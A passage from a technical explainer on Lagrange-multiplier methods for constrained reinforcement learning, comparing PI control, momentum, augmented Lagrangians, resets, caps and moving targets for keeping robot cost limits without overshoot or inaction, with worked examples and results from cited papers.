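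The step-by-step form can give a large penalty to a robot that has never exceeded its cost limit if the program resets λ to zero whenever it would become negative. Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has stood still for a thousand updates, with λ at 0. If its cost then rises to exactly 25, the violation goes from −25 to 0, so with K_P = 1 the step-by-step rule sets λ to 25, and λ stays there while the cost remains at the limit. The rule of Stooke and colleagues, which recomputes λ from I at each update, gives 0.

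### Why momentum makes overshoot worse

Many optimisers use *momentum*, which carries part of the previous step over into the next one. It often speeds up ordinary training, so a designer might expect it to help with λ. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that the two standard kinds, Polyak's and Nesterov's, are special cases of νPI. For Polyak's method with step size α and momentum m, the equivalent proportional gain is

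K_P = −αm/(1 − m)².

This is negative for any positive m. For Nesterov's method, the gain is never positive, whatever the sign of m. A negative K_P makes λ rise faster when the violation is shrinking and more slowly when it is growing, which is the opposite of what the designer wants.

In the worked example, setting m = 0.9 and α = 0.001 gives the same integral gain of 0.01 as before. λ is only 9 when the cost drops to zero, but it keeps rising for another 12 updates, to about 12, and doesn't return to zero until the 69th update. Its peak is lower than under the basic update, but most of the delay comes after the robot has become safe. Polyak's method with negative momentum has a positive K_P, which agrees with earlier findings that negative momentum helps when two learners work against each other.

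### Networks pruned too far

The best measurement of how much overshoot hurts performance comes from supervised learning. Sohrabi and colleagues trained networks to classify small images while limiting each restricted layer to 30% of its connections. They used the same kind of task as in their test of Adam, with a separate limit and multiplier for each layer. A layer that loses too many connections is a little like a robot that moves too little. It keeps fewer connections than the limit allows, so the network loses capacity it could have kept.

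| Rule for the multipliers | Test accuracy | Layer furthest below its limit | Layer closest to its limit, or furthest above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic update | 84.1% | 27.8 points below | 5.2 points below |
| Momentum of 0.3 | 82.5% | 26.3 points below | 2.3 points below |
| Basic update with resets | 85.3% | at the limit | 1.2 points above |
| νPI with K_P = 8 | 86.2% | 1.7 points below | 0.1 points above |

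Under the basic update, the most heavily pruned layer kept only about 2% of its connections. Resets, which set a multiplier to zero as soon as its limit is met, recovered 1.2 points of accuracy. νPI recovered 2.1 points with one K_P for all layers. These figures are averages over five seeds.

In this table, momentum overshot by about as much as the basic update, though its accuracy was lower. Negative momentum overshot too. So the results support νPI better than they support the explanation of why momentum fails.

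K_P can be set too high. In a version with a single limit for the whole network, increasing K_P steadily reduced the overshoot until the network stopped short of the limit and kept too many connections. Since the effect goes in one direction, a designer can find a good value by bisection.

PI control is easier to use on this task than in robot training because the program can compute exactly how many connections a layer is using. The violation therefore contains no sampling noise, and Sohrabi and colleagues left the smoothing off. In another of their tests, a classifier had to give positive predictions at equal rates to ten groups of people. The violation was noisy there, and λ became unstable without smoothing. With ν = 0.99, νPI reduced the largest violation faster than the basic update and reached a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for the basic update, but both ended with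 a similar violation.

Overpruning also differs from inaction in the gradient available for recovery. A motionless robot may have no useful gradient, but an overpruned network still classifies images and gets one from every image, so it can respond when λ falls. In the single-limit version, networks trained with the basic update did regain some of their lost connections later in training.

### Do other experiments find the same benefit?

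Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, found no significant difference between PI control and the basic update, even after considerable tuning. They used both as baselines for their own method, which aims to keep every episode within the limit. The underlying algorithm in each case was TRPO, and PI control used K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.1.

On a task in which a small robot drives to a goal, the basic update reached a reward of 2.96 at an average cost of 19.2, and PI control reached 2.90 at 18.2. With a simulated car, both reached a reward of 2.91, but the cost was 16.7 with the basic update and 13.7 with PI control. On a third task, which used a robot arm, the rewards were again almost equal and the cost was slightly lower with PI control.

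The two driving tasks, however, were a poor test of overshoot. Sootla and colleagues set the limit at 20, roughly the average cost of an agent trained without any limit. An agent that hardly breaks its limit builds up hardly any λ, so a proportional term has little to correct. On the first task, the unconstrained agent's cost was 16.2, lower than that of either constrained agent. The arm task is more relevant because its limit of 10 was well below the unconstrained cost of 18, but Sootla and colleagues report that none of the methods with multipliers converged there. They also acknowledge that PI control made training somewhat steadier.

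Their gains also matter. With K_P/K_I = 10, λ in the worked example peaks at 22.5, and the proportional term shortens its return to zero only from 60 updates to 50. A test with these settings could easily miss a benefit that would appear at a K_P/K_I of 100 or more.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison, and it used the same two gains plus a small derivative term. It trained robots with a limit of 25 and five seeds per setting. The table gives the average cost over all of training with PPO, with the standard deviation in brackets.

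| Robot and task | Basic update | PID |
|---|---|---|
| Car, pushing a box | 43.4 (18.7) | 33.7 (3.9) |
| Car, pressing buttons | 84.1 (40.2) | 69.0 (47.9) |
| Car, driving in circles | 33.5 (20.1) | 31.2 (10.3) |
| Racing car, driving to goals | 54.2 (21.0) | 49.0 (18.8) |
| Racing car, pushing a box | 35.5 (15.6) | 49.7 (20.0) |

PID had a lower average cost on four of the five tasks and a clearly higher one on the fifth, though most of the differences are smaller than the spread between seeds. PID also differed from the basic update in two ways, because it added proportional and derivative terms and used a smaller integral gain (a K_I of 0.01, compared with the basic update's step size of 0.035). The weaker integral term could explain why PID did worse on the fifth task, or why it did better on others.

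Zhang, Zhang and colleagues were proposing a replacement for PID control, so they had a reason to show its weaknesses. Their method estimates the disturbances that keep pushing the cost off target and corrects λ for them. It broke the cost limit less often than PID in all five of these tasks. However, the comparison focuses on violations, which a robot can avoid by standing still, so it leaves a gap in the evidence about inaction.

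The *HASARD* results favoured PID control, while in those of Spoor and colleagues its higher reward came with broken limits. Both are compatible with the theory, because PID control with very small gains reacts slowly, as any controller would. The benefit depends on the gains, and *CSPO* (2026), which uses PPO with a PID multiplier as one of its baselines, lists the extra settings as a drawback of the method.

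Good settings seem harder to choose when there are several limits. Lim and Yoo (2026) write in *LOCU* that Lagrangian methods become more sensitive to the multipliers' starting values and to tuning as the number of limits grows. They note that a Lagrangian adds all the penalties together, so the gradients of different costs can cancel out or reinforce one another. A controller that receives each violation separately has no information about these interactions. The wide range of good settings in Safety Gym came from tasks with a single limit.

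The proportional term leaves the memory in place, but some newer methods change it. *SPPID* (2026) includes a PI rule with built-in protection against windup. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) first computes the penalty the policy will face, including the floor at zero, and then updates the memory from the difference between that penalty and the memory's current value, so raw violations no longer go straight into the total. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) argues that PI control is equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method, an older way to get the same damping.

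## What does a damped or augmented Lagrangian change?

PI control calms the oscillation by changing the rule for λ. In 1987, Platt and Barr got the same friction in another way. They kept the rule for λ and added a quadratic penalty to the objective, so that the system minimises

f + λg + (c/2)g²,

where c is the strength of the penalty. This is the *augmented Lagrangian*, and for the robot g is still the violation J_C − d. The policy now changes at the rate

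θ′ = −∇f − (λ + cg)∇g,

while λ′ = ηg as before. Taking the rate of change of the first equation again gives

θ″ + (A + c∇g∇gᵀ + cg∇²g)θ′ + ηg∇g = 0.

The term c∇g∇gᵀ adds exactly the same damping as a proportional term of strength c. In the one-parameter model, the cost is linear, so ∇²g is zero and c damps the swings just as β did.

Under the basic update, the pull towards the limit comes from λ alone, which is why the cost overshoots. The damped or augmented Lagrangian adds a second pull, cg, which depends only on the current violation. It shrinks as the cost approaches the limit and reverses once the cost crosses it.

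Stooke and colleagues consider the remaining term, cg∇²g, a drawback compared with PI control because it can remove friction. This happens if the policy is over the limit and the cost curves downwards in the direction of travel. But the term is zero at the limit. Platt and Barr cite a theorem that when c is above some threshold c\*, there is friction in every direction at the solution, and therefore also in a region around it. Training that starts and stays in this region converges.

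A quadratic penalty without λ would always leave the robot over the limit. If λ\* is 1, the penalty balances the reward only where c times the violation equals 1, so the robot stays 1 unit over the limit at c = 1 and 100 units over at c = 0.01. When λ supplies the steady pull toward the limit, the quadratic term can shrink to zero at the solution, and c can be much smaller. In one of Platt and Barr's tests, which recovered a code from a noisy signal, any c from 0.02 to 2.0 damped the oscillations. A value of 0.2 was enough for both a 5 × 5 and a 20 × 20 grid.

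### Solutions that a fixed weight misses

The penalty also changes which solutions training can reach. In the earlier example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, no fixed weight led to the solution at x ≈ 0.52. At λ\*, the curve cos x + λ\* sin x has a peak there, where its second derivative is about −1.15. The quadratic penalty adds 0.75c to that, so the peak becomes a valley once c is above 1.54. Above about 4.6, it is also the lowest point of the interval. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* relies on the general result that, under standard regularity conditions, every strict local solution becomes a minimum of the augmented Lagrangian if c is large enough.

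The robot that should move in a random half of its episodes also benefits, because its best response no longer jumps between always moving and never moving. With c = 0.1, the best response has a constraint violation of (1 − λ)/c, so the robot moves in 52% of episodes at λ = 0.9 and 48% at λ = 1.1. It stops completely only when λ reaches 3.5.

### What happens after early violations

A cost limit allows any cost below d, so the penalty has to switch off there. The standard way to do this gives the policy an effective multiplier of

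m = max(0, λ + c(J_C − d)),

and the policy follows ∇J_R − m∇J_C. If λ is 15, c is 1 and the limit is 25, the robot pays no penalty until its average cost exceeds 10.

*PPO-EAL* (2026), a method for robot control, uses a simpler form that adds the quadratic penalty only above the limit. Its effective multiplier is λ + c·max(0, J_C − d). Both forms raise the penalty equally for a violation, but only the standard form lowers it when the cost is below the limit.

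The table shows both methods applied to the worked example, with 20 updates at a cost of 100, d = 25, η = 0.01 and c = 1. The standard form here updates λ by its own gradient, λ ← (1 − η/c)λ + (η/c)m. This is the same as the basic rule while m is positive. When m is zero, λ shrinks by 1% per update.

| Penalty per unit of cost | Basic update | Quadratic penalty only above the limit | Standard form |
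|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 updates at cost 100 | 15 | 90 | 90 |
| After one update at cost 0 | 14.75 | 14.75 | 0 |
| If the cost returns to 25 after 60 updates at cost 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 |

For the same history of costs, the simpler form makes inaction more likely, because it multiplies the peak penalty by six without shortening the time λ takes to return to zero. It can help only by ending the violation sooner. If the robot became safe after 5 updates instead of 20, λ would peak at 3.75 and return to zero in 15 updates.

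The standard form removes the penalty on a motionless robot at once, as PI control did. But λ fades more slowly than under the basic update, because it shrinks by 1% per update instead of a fixed 0.25. After 60 updates at zero cost, the robot can use about 17 of its 25 units of cost without any penalty. Above that, the penalty rises to 8.2 at the limit.

Strict limits remain a problem. At zero cost, the effective multiplier is λ − cd or zero, whichever is larger. With a limit of 1 and c = 1, the wait is the same 1,880 updates as under PI control. Setting c to 20 would release the robot immediately, but it would also have raised the penalty during the violations to about 2,000. With a limit of zero, a larger c doesn't help.

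In the classic version of the method, c is also the step size for λ, so each update sets λ to m. That version assumes the policy is close to optimal for the current penalty before λ changes, so a large violation would be unlikely to last 20 updates. If it does, c = 1 raises λ to 1,500, which again takes 60 updates at zero cost to fall back to zero. *CSPO* warns that using one number for both roles can make λ grow aggressively and oscillate in deep reinforcement learning.

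### Why PI control is nearly the same method

For a constraint that requires equality, a short calculation shows the connection. Write g_t for the violation at step t. The effective multiplier is m_t = λ_t + cg_t, and λ_(t+1) = λ_t + ηg_(t+1). Therefore

m_(t+1) = m_t + ηg_(t+1) + c(g_(t+1) − g_t).

This is the step-by-step PI rule from the previous section without smoothing, with K_I = η and K_P = c. *Dual Optimistic Ascent* proves that the two methods produce the same policy at every step if their starting values correspond. The result holds for any optimiser that uses only gradients, including Adam, because both methods give it the same gradients.

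With a limit, the step-by-step PI rule and the augmented Lagrangian have the same stable solutions but can take different paths to them. The step-by-step PI rule applies a floor at zero once, while the augmented Lagrangian applies one floor to λ and another to m. The augmented Lagrangian therefore avoids the penalty that the step-by-step PI rule can impose on a motionless robot whose cost rises exactly to the limit.

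The equivalence also requires the policy to take only one step between updates of λ. PPO takes many steps on each batch of experience, and PI control keeps λ fixed during those steps. If the measured violation is 75 and K_P is 1, the proportional term adds 75 to the penalty until the next batch, even if the policy has already improved. With the augmented Lagrangian, the penalty falls during the batch as the predicted cost falls. *Dual Optimistic Ascent* recommends the explicit augmented Lagrangian when the policy takes several steps per update of λ.

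*SPPID*, published in September 2026 by Centorrino and colleagues, extends the analysis to derivative control. For equality constraints, the derivative term slows any policy change that would alter the constraint's value. In the one-parameter model, a derivative gain of k_D divides the speed by 1 + k_D a². As the gain goes to infinity, the system can only move in directions that leave the violation unchanged. Adding a derivative term for limits is still an open problem because the term interacts badly with the floor at zero.

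For limits, *SPPID* uses a PI controller with protection against windup:

m = max(0, λ + K_P g), λ′ = k(m − λ).

In the worked example, if λ had no floor, a robot that stayed at zero cost for 1,000 updates would take λ down to −250. A later violation of 75 could then continue for 333 updates before the robot received any penalty. The *SPPID* controller prevents this drift by returning λ to zero whenever m is zero, but it doesn't prevent the buildup from early violations. During a violation it accumulates like any other integral controller, and with K_P = 1 and k = 0.01 it builds up the same 15.

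### Do robots keep their reward?

In 2023, Dai, Ji and colleagues combined the standard form with PPO in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, APPO, uses one number as both the penalty strength and the step size for λ, and increases it when violations stay large. APPO earned more reward than the basic update on seven of eight tasks and the same on the other. Both methods met every limit on average, so APPO didn't earn the extra reward by breaking them.

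In one task, a four-legged robot had to run under a cost limit of about 103. The basic update settled at a cost of 81, leaving part of its allowance unused, but its robot was still running. APPO settled at 102 and earned 7% more reward than the basic update. Dai and colleagues also emphasise an average gain of 41% over several methods on a task in which a car presses buttons, but the rewards there were tiny. APPO earned 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval of ±2.4, and the basic update earned 1.8.

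*CSPO* adjusts the penalty to the steepness of the cost. If a small change in the policy changes the cost a lot, a strong correction can easily overshoot. On a straight slope, the shortest step that removes a violation g has length g/‖∇g‖. *CSPO* aims for a fraction α of that step, which gives an effective multiplier of

λ + α·max(0, g)/‖∇g‖².

With α = 0.3 and a violation of 75, the extra penalty is 22.5 where the gradient has length 1 and 0.225 where it has length 10. The program also caps and smooths the scaling factor, because very small gradients would otherwise produce huge penalties.

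The next table gives average reward, with average cost in brackets, for tasks with a cost limit of 25. The first two rows come from Dai and colleagues, and the others from *CSPO*, which tested its own method with five seeds per task.

| Task | Basic update | PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals (Dai) | 16.2 (22.2) | 11.3 (24.8) | 23.6 (24.3) | not tested |
| Point robot, buttons (Dai) | 6.6 (17.8) | 2.3 (20.1) | 8.6 (20.4) | not tested |
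| Point robot, goals | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) | 23.12 (24.3) | 23.79 (23.7) |
| Point robot, buttons | 9.05 (24.1) | 1.39 (24.0) | 9.01 (25.2) | 10.15 (24.4) |
| Ant, running | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 2,961 (24.5) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| HalfCheetah, running | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 1,771 (23.1) | 2,008 (15.5) |

*CSPO* preserved reward in most tasks. It earned more than the basic update in eight of nine, and in the ninth the basic update exceeded the cost limit. The exception in the table is HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where *CSPO* earned 28% less than PID control and its cost was almost 10 units below the limit. APPO earned less than the basic update in three of the four tasks, so its advantage looks less reliable here than in its own paper. PID control did badly with the point robot in both papers, but its cost was close to the limit, so those robots were probably moving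 without achieving much.

*CSPO* also measured how policies recovered after breaking their cost limit. In the point robot's goal task, it brought the cost back under the limit in 3.1 rounds of training on average, compared with 7.1 for the basic update. In a task where a car pressed buttons, the basic update kept 85% of its reward during recovery, while *CSPO* kept all of it on average, though results varied widely between seeds. These figures suggest that a faster correction need not reduce reward, but they don't show how many runs ended in inaction.

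A test of the starting value of λ is closer to that question. When λ started at 0.1, *CSPO* earned less reward and persistently left part of its allowance unused, while starting values from 0.001 to 0.05 all gave similar results. The basic update was even more sensitive to the starting value. *CSPO*'s result is to be expected because its extra penalty acts only above the limit, so it can shorten a violation but can't offset a multiplier that is already too high.

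### A multiplier for every state

Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the augmented Lagrangian to a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. Their method, ALaM, computes a target for each state,

max(0, λ(x) + c(F(x) − d)),

where F(x) is the predicted discounted count of future violations from state x. The network then learns to match these targets, in the same way that a network learns to match labelled examples. The penalty strength c grows by 1% whenever a measure of violation is too high, up to a cap of 5.

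To avoid overly conservative policies, Zhang and colleagues set d to 0.1 instead of zero, so the targets can push a multiplier down as well as up. But with c at its cap, a target can still exceed the current multiplier by almost 500 and fall below it by at most 0.5. In practice the network moves only a small part of the way toward each target, because it learns slowly and updates once every 200 policy steps.

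Zhang and colleagues built all the multiplier methods in the comparison on the same learning algorithm, SAC. On eight tasks with five seeds each, ALaM had the best overall combination of reward and cost, so it did not achieve safety through inactivity. PID control and a version of APPO reduced the oscillations but often lowered reward. In the button tasks, PID control was among the methods that became too cautious.

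ALaM's success depended on its training method as well as the quadratic penalty. When Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty but trained the network by the usual gradient rule, the oscillations grew and performance fell. Maps of the multipliers suggest why. At high speeds, an ordinary multiplier network marked the whole arena as dangerous, including the safe ground, while ALaM still distinguished hazards from free space.

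### When the penalty is too strong

A large c can keep a policy from moving. In the one-parameter model, c = 1.9 is enough to stop the oscillations. Raising it to 100 makes the last part of the approach to the limit about a hundred times slower, because the damping is so strong. The policy's step size also has to shrink, because ordinary gradient steps are stable only below 2/(h + ca²), which is 1 at c = 1.9 and about 0.02 at c = 100. Smaller steps slow learning in every direction, including those that would increase the reward without affecting the cost. Such a problem is called *ill-conditioned*, and *Dual Optimistic Ascent* proves that PI control becomes ill-conditioned in the same way when its proportional gain grows.

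Early violations make a strong penalty riskier. At c = 100, a violation of 75 adds 7,500 to the penalty on each unit of cost, so training strongly pushes the policy to stop moving before it has learned to move well. The penalty disappears once the robot is safe, but by then its random movements may have become too small for it to rediscover the task. Platt and Barr describe a similar dilemma for quadratic penalties without a multiplier. Weak penalties leave the constraint unmet, while strong ones meet it quickly but cause the optimization to get stuck in a poor local minimum.

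Raising c automatically can give early violations a second lasting effect. In APPO and ALaM, c can rise but never fall, so a bad start may leave a stronger penalty for the rest of training. Their measure of violation also counts unused allowance while λ is positive, so c may keep growing for a while after the robot has become safe. In ALaM, the cap limits this effect.

Theory does little to rule this out. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the final policy itself approaches the best one, provided the program solves the policy's problem ever more accurately before each update of λ. They show how to do this for finite tables of states and for a simple class of policies, but not for neural networks. In their tests with neural networks, the method did about as well as the basic update and CPO.

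The proof for ALaM assumes that reward is a concave function of the policy and that the constraints are convex, and the convergence results for limits in *SPPID* also require a convex problem. Neural network policies generally satisfy neither assumption. *Dual Optimistic Ascent* doesn't need convexity, but its guarantee for limits is local, so training has to start close enough to a solution.

Standing still can be such a local solution. If every small change to a motionless policy lowers its reward, and its cost is below the limit, the policy is a local optimum with λ = 0. The augmented Lagrangian preserves all local optima of the constrained problem, including this one. A robot that has settled there can stay there however well the method damps oscillations, because the penalty is already zero and small changes to the policy still lower the reward.

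## Which other measures keep the multiplier from running away?

PI control and the augmented Lagrangian can cancel the penalty as soon as the cost drops, but they still keep a running total of past violations. Other methods let that total decay, reset it, cap it, or loosen the limit at the start so that less builds up.

The table shows how many updates at zero cost bring λ back to zero after the worked example's 20 updates at a cost of 100. The weighted average gives the newest violation a weight of 10%. The reset sets λ to zero once the robot meets the limit, and the cap holds λ at 5 or below. The moving target starts at a cost of 100 and tightens towards the limit.

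| Cost limit d | Basic update | Weighted average | Reset | Cap of 5 | Moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60 | 13 | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 180 | 21 | 1 | 50 | 14 |
| 5 | 380 | 28 | 1 | 100 | 18 |
| 1 | 1,980 | 43 | 1 | 500 | 26 |
| 0 | never | never, but λ shrinks by 10% per update | 1 | never | 30 |

As before, the example gives the robot the same costs under every rule, which here flatters the methods with weaker penalties.

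### Letting old violations fade

Zhang and colleagues (2022) keep the three terms of PID control but replace the running total with a weighted average of violations:

I ← I + w(Δ − I),

where Δ is the current violation J_C − d and w is a number between 0 and 1. Each update multiplies the weight of every older violation by 1 − w. With w = 0.1, a violation has lost more than half its weight after seven updates.

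In the worked example, the average I reaches about 66 after 20 updates, and it could never exceed 75, the size of the violation, however long the violation lasted. Once the cost is zero, I moves towards −25 and falls below zero 13 updates later. With an integral gain K_I of 0.1, the first violation raises λ by 0.75, as under the basic update, but λ peaks at 6.6 instead of 15.

Strict limits gain the most, because the average fades even if the robot has no unused allowance. (The algorithm printed in the paper applies the floor at zero to Δ − I, so I could rise but never fall. The equation in the paper's text, used here, doesn't have this problem.)

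Using a weighted average instead of a running total leaves a lasting violation. A running total stays constant when the violation is zero, but the weighted average I stays constant only when the violation Δ equals I, so a positive λ requires a positive violation. Without a proportional term, the robot ends up λ\*/K_I over its limit. If λ\* is 1 and K_I is 0.1, its cost settles at 35 instead of 25. Raising K_I to 1 reduces the excess from 10 to 1, but λ then peaks at 66. The regularized method of Ding and colleagues shrinks λ slightly at each update, so the effect of past violations also fades.

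Zhang and colleagues compared three controllers on a task in which a simulated car drives to goals under a cost limit of 25. Ordinary PID control often broke the limit and its reward was erratic, while their own rule, the weighted average, met the limit with good reward. Proportional control alone earned little reward, which they attribute to its permanent error. In theory the weighted average has such an error too, but it may not have mattered here because the car considers several actions at each step and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, which keeps the cost down whatever λ is.

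### Setting the multiplier back to zero

Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues propose a more drastic remedy, the *dual restart*, in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022). λ follows the basic update while the cost is above the limit and is reset to zero as soon as the cost is at or below it.

The original problem justifies this reset. For any policy within the limit, λ = 0 minimizes the Lagrangian, so the reset jumps straight to the value that the basic update approaches in small steps. It even works with a limit of zero, provided that the program resets λ when the cost equals the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues describe a version that resets λ only when the cost is strictly below the limit, which never happens with a limit of zero.

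Gallego-Posada and colleagues used resets to train neural networks that could keep only a set share of their units active. Without resets, a network that recognised handwritten digits kept losing units after it had met its 30% limit. Resets let training go back to improving accuracy, and the earlier results on pruned image classifiers also showed a gain in accuracy.

The researchers concede that resets can leave a network slightly over its limit. In their largest experiment, on the ImageNet photo collection, all eight networks finished above their targets, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. One would expect this one-sided error from a rule that discards the penalty whenever the limit is met.

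With a robot, the program has to estimate the average cost from a batch of episodes. Suppose λ\* is 1 and the robot's true cost is at its limit of 25. About half of the batches will come out below 25 by chance, and each one resets λ to zero. If the estimates typically miss by 5, a batch above the limit adds only about 0.04 to λ, so λ usually stays below 0.1, which is far too low to hold the robot at its limit. Its cost then rises until batches rarely come out below 25.

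Sohrabi and colleagues give two further reasons why a constraint can wrongly appear to be satisfied. Rounding errors can push a value just below the limit, and a policy may meet the limit only briefly before breaking it again. They tested resets on a classifier that must keep every training example at least a fixed distance from its decision boundary. The examples exactly at that distance determine the boundary and need positive multipliers, so resetting those multipliers disrupted training.

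A designer could reset λ only after ten batches in a row below the limit. In the worked example, that would take 10 updates instead of 60. If the batches are independent, a robot exactly at its limit would trigger a false reset about once every 2,000 updates, instead of once every two under the original rule.

### Putting a ceiling on the multiplier

The simplest safeguard is a maximum value, λ_max:

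λ ← min(λ_max, max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))).

With a cap of 5, λ stops rising after seven updates in the worked example, even if violations continue. It then takes λ_max/(ηd) updates at zero cost to return to zero, however long the violation lasted. If the limit d is zero, λ stays at the cap.

If the cap is below λ\*, the penalty can't enforce the limit. The robot from the earlier example can only move, for a reward of 50 and a cost of 50, or stand still, and its λ\* is 1. Under a cap of 0.9, moving scores at least 5 more than standing still, so the robot moves in every episode. Its cost remains at twice the limit however long training continues, and λ stays at 0.9.

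A designer can use the bound λ\* ≤ R\*/d to choose a safe cap on λ. If the designer knows that no policy can earn more than 100 and the limit is 25, then λ\* can't exceed 4. But with a limit of 1 the bound gives a cap of 100, five times the peak in the worked example, and with a limit of zero it gives no cap. So a cap chosen this way helps least where λ takes longest to come down. The normalised multipliers of Roy and colleagues don't solve this problem, because they bound each weight but not the penalty relative to the reward.

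Zhang, Zhang and colleagues capped the multiplier at 100 when they tested PID control and their own method. With their PID gains, λ would peak at 22.5 in the worked example, so the cap would never take effect. A cap that high can prevent numerical problems, but it does little to keep a robot moving.

In PID control, it also matters whether the program caps λ itself or the integral term, the running sum of past violations used to compute λ. If it caps only λ, at 5, the integral term still climbs to a value that would give a λ of 15. After the robot becomes safe, λ stays at 5 for another 40 updates and then takes 20 more to reach zero, the same 60 updates it would take with no cap.

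*Back-calculation*, the old remedy for windup described earlier, corrects the memory instead. In the form that Lawrence and colleagues use, with only an integral term, the requested multiplier is

λ_raw = K_I × (sum of violations) + ρ × (sum of past values of λ − λ_raw),

and λ is λ_raw held between 0 and the cap. While λ_raw is above the cap, each difference is negative and pulls it back down. With ρ = 0.1, λ returns to zero after 32 updates instead of 60, and with ρ = 0.5 after 22. With ρ = 1 it takes 20, the same as capping the memory directly. *SPPID* applies a similar correction at the floor of zero.

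### Adjusting how fast the multiplier learns

Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, let the program tune the step size of λ during training. Their method, MetaL, uses the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + αe^a(J_C − d)),

where α is fixed and a changes. The robot has a network that predicts its future reward minus penalties. After each update, the program measures the network's error on experience it has set aside, and adjusts a in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

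When the limit was achievable, early violations raised the step size, so λ climbed faster. Once the cost was close to the limit, the step size fell and λ settled. By itself, the faster climb could make an overshoot worse.

When the limit was impossible to meet, the step size shrank almost to zero and λ stopped changing. The robot kept earning reward while breaking the limit, whereas its reward collapsed under an ordinary adaptive multiplier. Calian and colleagues intend the method for limits whose violation is "undesirable but not catastrophic".

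The results are averages over four simulated bodies, several limits and several difficulty levels, including impossible combinations. An agent could earn a reward of at most 1,000.

| Method | Reward | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 928 | 0.49 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary adaptive multiplier | 648 | 0.17 |
| Fixed λ of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 |
| Fixed λ of 1 | 684 | 0.17 |
| Fixed λ of 100 | 315 | 0.20 |

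A fixed λ of 0.1 did almost as well as MetaL, so keeping λ small may account for much of the benefit. Raising the fixed λ from 1 to 100 cut the reward by more than half without reducing violations.

The update for a is itself multiplied by e^a, so once the step size is close to zero, it recovers very slowly. If λ freezes just after an overshoot, it could get stuck at a value that keeps the robot inactive. Calian and colleagues don't report such a case in their experiments.

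### Starting with a looser limit

Instead of correcting λ after it has grown, a designer can ask for less at the start. The legged robots that learned to walk under gradually rising penalties are one example. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues do something similar with an adaptive multiplier. In their method, ADRC-Lagrangian, λ responds to the gap between the cost and a moving target r(t):

r(t) = d + (x₀ − d)e^(−ct) + (v₀ + c(x₀ − d))te^(−ct).

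Here x₀ is the cost at the start of training, v₀ is its initial rate of change, and c sets how fast the target tightens. The formula solves

r″ = −2cr′ − c²(r − d),

which describes a mass on a spring with just enough friction to settle without oscillating. The target therefore starts where the robot already is and approaches the limit smoothly.

In the worked example, with v₀ = 0 and c = 0.1, the target starts at 100 and falls to 80 after 10 updates, 55 after 20 and 32 after 40. If the basic update for λ uses r in place of d, λ reaches only 3.8 by the time the robot becomes safe. λ then falls quickly, because a cost of 0 is far below a target of 55.

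Even with a limit of zero, λ returns to zero in the example, but only just. If the robot spent 21 updates instead of 20 at a cost of 100, λ would never return to zero, because the tightening target would leave too little allowance to cancel the earlier violations. The speed c therefore has to suit the time the robot needs to learn, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance.

ADRC-Lagrangian combines the moving target with an estimate of the disturbances that push the cost away from it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that it cut the share of episodes over the limit by up to 74%. With PPO on the five tasks described earlier, it cut that share by between 32% and 60% relative to PID control.

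It is hard to tell how much of this came from the target. On the task of driving a racing car to goals, the full method exceeded the limit in 33% of episodes, compared with 79% for PID control. Without the moving target, the figure was 54% or 65%, depending on which of two tables in the paper is labeled correctly. Either way, the target helped on this task. Slower tightening also seemed to help there, with violations in about a third of episodes at c = 0.05 or 0.1 and in 63% at c = 0.25. Results on a box-pushing task showed no clear pattern.

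The effect on reward was mixed. With PPO, the average reward during training for Hopper, a one-legged robot, was 15% lower than under PID control. With TRPO it was 25% lower, and the average cost was 12, less than half the limit of 25. For Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, reward was 29% higher with TRPO and 11% lower with PPO.

One test suggests that the method can become overcautious. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues injected moderate noise into Swimmer's training, the average cost dropped from 21 to 8. They cite this and the rarer violations as evidence of robustness, but the reward also fell by more than half. With stronger noise, the cost rose back to 20 and the reward fell further, so overcaution can't fully explain the lost reward.

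Easing in allows more violations early in training to keep the penalty smaller later. With v₀ = 0, the target allows a total excess cost of about 2(x₀ − d)/c over all updates, which is about 1,500 in the worked example. If each update uses 20 episodes, the robot may spend about 30,000 more steps inside hazards than the limit allows. In simulation, ADRC-Lagrangian still had fewer total violations throughout training than methods that enforced the limit from the start. On real equipment, though, safer behaviour later would not undo the damage from a few early collisions.

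### Penalising the policy before it reaches the limit

When early violations are unacceptable, the penalty has to begin sooner. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a penalty that grows as the cost approaches the limit from below. In effect, the multiplier is

λ = 1/(τ(d − J_C)) if the cost is at least 1/τ² below the limit, and λ = τ otherwise.

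With τ = 5 and a limit of 25, λ is 0.008 at a cost of 0 and 0.2 at a cost of 24. It reaches 5 at a cost of 24.96 and doesn't rise above that.

An early violation raises λ above zero, and ordinary Lagrangian methods can then penalize the robot even when it is within the limit. Yang and colleagues argue that these methods apply no penalty until the robot breaks the limit, but that is true only while λ is zero.

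Their multiplier depends only on the current cost, so it can't build up over time. In the worked example, it is 5 throughout the violation and drops to 0.008 as soon as the cost reaches zero. But if the limit is zero, a motionless robot is already at the boundary, and the multiplier stays at 5.

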